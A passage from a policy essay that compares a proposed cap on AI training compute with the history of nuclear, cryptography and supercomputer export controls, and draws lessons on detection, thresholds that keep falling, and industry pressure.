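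It is unclear whether states would have similar motives to forgo dangerous AI. Nuclear weapons earn no money, and a state can often rely on an ally's arsenal instead. Advanced AI is profitable long before it becomes catastrophic, so governments would have to give up much more. But an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, whereas a bomb is useful to its owner. Leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to abstain, though a rival who thought the system controllable would lack that reason.

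A lack of motive also provides less protection as more people gain the ability to build something. If each capable party has a 0.1% chance of trying in any year, the chance that at least one tries that year is about 2% with twenty capable states and over 99.9% with 10,000 capable groups. Diplomats also can't offer security guarantees to 10,000 groups they haven't identified, as they can to twenty governments.

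### Chips and uranium compared

AI chips resemble fissile material in some ways that matter for enforcement and differ in others.

| | Fissile material | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Reactors and enrichment plants | A few advanced chip factories |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible for chips, easy for models |
| Amount needed | Largely fixed by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
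| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | A few years for most chips, unlimited for models |
| Legitimate users | Mainly power companies and laboratories | Much of the economy |
| Time for a declared site to produce something forbidden | Days to weeks | About a day for 10,000 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP |

Chips and enriched uranium are most alike at the factory. Both are hard to make, and governments can count them as they leave the plant, so several of the proposed chip controls start with the manufacturer. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a hidden stock wears out, while Iran's enriched uranium will remain usable for centuries.

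Large data centres are also easier to see than centrifuge plants. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 13 megawatts on 2,000 square metres, or 6,500 watts per square metre. That is forty times the power density of a centrifuge plant and not far below that of a gaseous diffusion plant. A cluster of 16 chips is no longer easier to detect than a centrifuge plant.

Both enrichment plants and data centres can be declared to inspectors and later turned to forbidden work. Wood and colleagues note that a plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could enrich enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year, and that operators could start converting it within days. Nuclear safeguards are supposed to detect a violation early enough for governments to respond, and this "rapid breakout" leaves them little time. A data centre could switch to a forbidden training run even faster, because its owner only has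 to load different software. Periodic visits would therefore not be enough for large data centres, and inspectors would need continuous monitoring or a way to cut the power.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how far the amount needed can fall. Better bomb designs can use somewhat less material, but physics limits the saving. If the significant quantity of uranium-235 fell threefold a year, as the compute requirement may, it would drop from 25 kg to about 100 grams in five years. Iran's 2025 stock would then be enough for over 2,500 bombs instead of ten. Inspectors would have to account for amounts they now treat as measurement error.

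The centrifuge made enrichment plants much smaller, so nuclear inspectors have faced something like an efficiency gain, but it was mainly one large step. Kemp says the technology needed for a bomb has since stayed the same while countries' industrial abilities have improved. In AI, the compute needed for a given capability is also falling.

The other major difference is that a trained model can be copied. Khan could carry away blueprints, but every new bomb needs its own nuclear material, which gives inspectors another chance to intervene. Someone who steals a trained model already has the finished product, and material accounting can't track its copies.

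### Which lessons carry over

Controls work best when governments introduce them early. The four centrifuge powers classified their research after Zippe's report was available, so they could protect later improvements but not the basic machine. Governments that restricted AI research now could likewise keep unpublished improvements from spreading, but the Transformer and many later methods are already public. The American government had cleared only 495 people for centrifuge secrets by late 1966, far fewer than the thousands who work at leading AI companies, and the technology still leaked through one employee of a European partner.

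The fifteen years between the centrifuge agreement and Khan's theft were valuable because governments also used them to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time centrifuge technology spread widely, most states had promised not to build weapons and had accepted inspections. A compute cap could give governments time to negotiate a similar agreement on AI, but probably less than fifteen years, because a compute requirement that falls threefold a year would fall about 14-million-fold over that period.

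Nuclear controls have lasted even as bombs became technically easier to make, because making one is still feasible only for states. A small centrifuge plant still costs millions of dollars and needs dozens of skilled workers, and a bomb also requires uranium and a workable design. Kemp's $20 million plant costs about 40 times as much as a cluster of 16 H100s and about 8,000 times as much as a top gaming card. If dangerous AI still needed a large data centre, governments could combine chip accounting with political agreements, much as they do for uranium. If it needed only a gaming card, they would have to restrain private individuals, which nuclear diplomacy has never had to do on that scale.

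## What controls on cryptography and supercomputers show

The history of encryption and fast computers is a closer guide than that of nuclear weapons to what happens when a dangerous system needs less hardware every year and ordinary hardware keeps improving. Encryption and fast computers became cheap and common while the United States was trying to control them, whereas nuclear weapons have stayed rare partly because fissile material is still hard to make.

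### The NSA and university researchers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), advanced encryption in the United States was largely confined until the 1970s to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. University researchers then began to publish strong methods of their own. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used.

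In 1977, an engineering society planning a symposium on new cryptographic methods received a letter warning that the talks might break arms-export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The talks went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

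In 1978 the Patent Office went further and barred George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, from disclosing the principles of an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government withdrew them within months.

The NSA also tried to influence who paid for the research. In 1980, it objected to grant proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the RSA encryption method, and invited them to discuss NSA support instead. The National Science Foundation funded both anyway. If a result might need classification, Adleman's grant required him to hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

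The Encryption Compendium says the NSA sought a law to limit publication but failed to get one. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer then proposed voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time and could ignore the NSA's advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that the scheme would become compulsory. By 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it resolved those concerns with the authors. The scheme was still running in 1996, and the National Research Council found no sign of lasting harm to research.

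This record shows that researchers can tolerate a light form of review, but it is weak evidence that review can keep a field's results from spreading. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, was already public when the scheme began, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Wallerstein adds that cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, few of them troublesome, and that the NSA knew the subject well. AI has tens of thousands of researchers, many of whom are trying to make training cheaper.

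### Limits on key length

Export controls on encryption products had more effect. In the mid-1990s, American law still treated most products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, which companies could not export without a licence. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of testing them all. The table shows how long a computer testing a million keys a second would need to try every key.

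| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it was used or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days | Usual export limit in the mid-1990s |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,300 years | Data Encryption Standard, 1977 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 580,000 years | Proposed export limit in 1995 if a third party could recover the key |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | IBM's original design for the 1977 standard |

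Faster computers weaken any fixed limit. A machine a thousand times as fast would try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes. The government wanted foreign customers to have keys that the NSA could break, but as computing became cheaper, criminals and foreign spies could break them too.

Officials sought a compromise that allowed stronger encryption while preserving their access. In 1993, the White House proposed a standard for encrypted telephones built around the Clipper chip, which would let police recover the key to a call. Almost all the written comments opposed it. The government adopted it anyway in 1994, but only as a voluntary standard.

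By then, strong encryption was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. Federal investigators investigated him for about three years for a possible export violation, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. A later version left the country as printed books, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers.

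Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, also challenged the rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in May 1999 that the rules imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code, the human-readable text of a program. The court withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place. The ruling therefore left no binding precedent for researchers who might challenge a ban on publishing AI methods.

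In January 2000, the Commerce Department began to let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

### Whom the limits delayed

The limits mainly delayed strong encryption in ordinary products sold abroad. Some Americans had weaker protection too, because companies didn't always make a separate version for the home market. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get PGP. The delay may still have helped the NSA, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, but outsiders can't judge how much the agency learned from weakly encrypted messages.

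A compute cap would need almost the opposite result, because its purpose is to stop a few determined violators. Delaying when ordinary customers get a product would not serve that purpose.

The weak keys also outlasted the rules that required them. Internet software of the 1990s included an "export-grade" mode, and many servers still accepted it in 2015. That year, researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which an eavesdropper tricks modern computers into using the old mode. Americans were vulnerable as well as foreigners. The mode used 512-bit public keys, which are weak because public-key methods need much longer keys than those in the table. Attackers could break some of them within hours on rented computers. Designers of chips that block AI training should expect similar trouble, because a restriction built into millions of devices can become a security flaw long after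 the policy has changed.

### Supercomputer thresholds

People can send encryption software abroad in seconds, but a 1980s supercomputer filled a room and needed its manufacturer's help to install. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, judge that controls on such machines were very effective during the Cold War. The fastest machine the Soviet Union put into series production, in the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second, compared with a peak of 160 million for the American Cray-1 of 1976.

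The United States and Japan, then the main producers of supercomputers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports. They first controlled a list of about ten machines, and in 1991 adopted a speed threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculate this speed from a machine's hardware specifications. The table gives the speed above which American exporters needed a licence for countries such as Russia and China. It draws mainly on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

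| Date of decision | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| By mid-2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose about 970-fold in less than eleven years, nearly doubling each year on average. By 2004, a typical new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991.

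### When a control is justified

Goodman and colleagues wanted a repeatable way to set the control threshold. They started from three premises: some task important to national security must need a fast computer, hostile countries must be able to use one, and governments must be able to keep such computers from them.

The last premise sets the threshold's lower limit at the speed of the fastest computer that governments can't control at a tolerable cost. Control is harder when machines are small, many dealers sell them, and owners can add processors later. The first premise sets the upper limit at the lowest speed that is useful for a sensitive task. A control is justified only while the upper limit is above the lower one.

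In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues estimated that computers up to 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. They expected that limit to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. One group of military tasks, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed about 10,000. A valid threshold was therefore still possible in 1995, but controls would soon no longer cover the first group. Computers good enough to design a basic nuclear weapon were already beyond control.

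The 1995 forecast proved too low, mainly because it gave little weight to clusters of ordinary computers. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, says that by May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was more than four times the level forecast for the end of the decade. GAO called the controls ineffective, though experts at a nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 also concluded that a cluster was not equivalent to a single fast machine. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) had found the controls still viable but much weaker than before.

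### Thresholds that rose too soon

The threshold also rose for reasons other than technology. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed a request from a computer-industry coalition. The White House justified it by predicting that servers of that speed would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a server by May, and that officials had relied on information from the industry. GAO's 1998 testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, had found no unrestricted foreign source of machines above 2,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, and American manufacturers had reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors.

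This shows that governments may abandon a control before it becomes technically impossible to enforce. It doesn't prove that the old thresholds were enforceable, because a dealer could still resell an American workstation to a forbidden buyer. Governments could also abandon a compute cap early if companies persuaded officials that hidden training was already unstoppable.

Enforcement after a sale was also weak. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and moved them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiation. A Chinese military institute got a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor, though it went back to the United States the same year. In 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, even though they knew which machines they had to inspect.

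### The same test for training compute

In the Stanford framework, the uncontrollable level rises quickly, while the speed needed for a given task falls slowly as software improves. In AI, both can change quickly. The table applies the test to the earlier example of a dangerous system that needs 10^28 FLOP today. It assumes that the compute required falls threefold a year. It also assumes a one-year training run at a hidden 10-megawatt site, which is about the smallest that satellites reliably find, and that the site's computing power grows by a factor of 1.6 a year.

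| Years from now | FLOP a dangerous system needs | FLOP a hidden site can supply | Need divided by supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^28 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^27 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.3 |

According to the crossing-time formula, satellites will be unable to detect the dangerous run after 2.2 years, so they can't be used to enforce a cap that forbids it.

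Many of the military tasks also had deadlines that training lacks. A warship must detect a missile within seconds, so a slow computer is useless for the task. A hidden developer with slow chips can train for two years instead of one.

When ordinary computers overtook a supercomputer threshold, officials could raise it. They stopped trying to restrict tasks that needed less computing power than the new threshold but kept restricting those that needed more, and new tasks kept appearing above it. Advocates of a cap on superintelligence can't do the same, because raising the cap to match what hidden sites can do might make the dangerous run legal. Raising the cap is an option only where different dangers require different amounts of compute. For example, a cap that could no longer prevent models that help make weapons might still prevent a superintelligence that needed a thousand times as much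 compute.

Delay in lowering a compute cap would also leave it too loose, whereas Goodman and colleagues complain that export thresholds became too strict because officials put off reviews until industry pressure built up. In 1997, Congress required a six-month wait before the president could raise the level at which exporters had to give notice. If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, it would drop by 42% during the same wait before lowering a cap.

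Goodman and colleagues could update the uncontrollable level from sales brochures and trade publications, but nobody can look up how little compute a superintelligence needs. Even for existing military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, reported that security officials had found no definitive line between useful and harmless levels of computing power. The speed measure also had gaps similar to those in FLOP caps. It didn't account for clusters, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control forum, adopted a replacement in 2005.

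### Stakes, states and industry

A single violation of the older controls did limited damage. A smuggled supercomputer could help a country refine its weapons, but the designers of the first atomic bombs had used slide rules. Strong encryption hindered American spies but also protected American banks. Governments could reasonably give up such controls once they seemed to do more harm than good. If leaders believed that one hidden training run could kill everyone, they would have a much better reason to keep enforcing a compute cap, but they would also need far more complete enforcement than either programme achieved.

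The older controls also required less of their members than an AI cap would. CoCom, the Western export-control body founded in 1949, restricted sales to the Soviet bloc but left its members free to build whatever they liked. Its members could block one another's exports, but CoCom dissolved in 1994 after they could no longer agree on which countries to restrict. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, each of 33 countries decided for itself what to license. The United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS without the other members' agreement, and the members raised the shared control list's threshold to match later that year. An AI cap would restrict its members' own companies, and China, the main target of many export controls, would have to help enforce it.

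The controls gave countries outside them a reason to build their own supercomputers. India bought a Cray for its weather bureau in 1986, under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian institutes responded by linking commercial processors, and by 1992 they had a supercomputer that performed 1.5 billion operations a second. They later installed such machines in Canada, Germany and Russia. A country that rejected an AI cap could likewise build clusters from its own chips, though advanced chip factories are much harder to build than clusters.

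A compute cap would face stronger commercial opposition than the supercomputer controls did. In 1993, a Silicon Graphics employee challenged President Clinton during a visit because her company's workstations had become fast enough to count as supercomputers. But the industry was small. Goodman and colleagues report 1994 sales of $2.5 billion for parallel computers, including high-end workstations. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 80,000 H100s, equal in number to 0.4% of the world's leading AI chips.

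The higher thresholds that computer makers wanted were also easy to grant, because each increase let the companies sell more and required no new inspections. Each reduction in a compute cap, by contrast, would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before, and governments would have to impose it on some of their most valuable companies.
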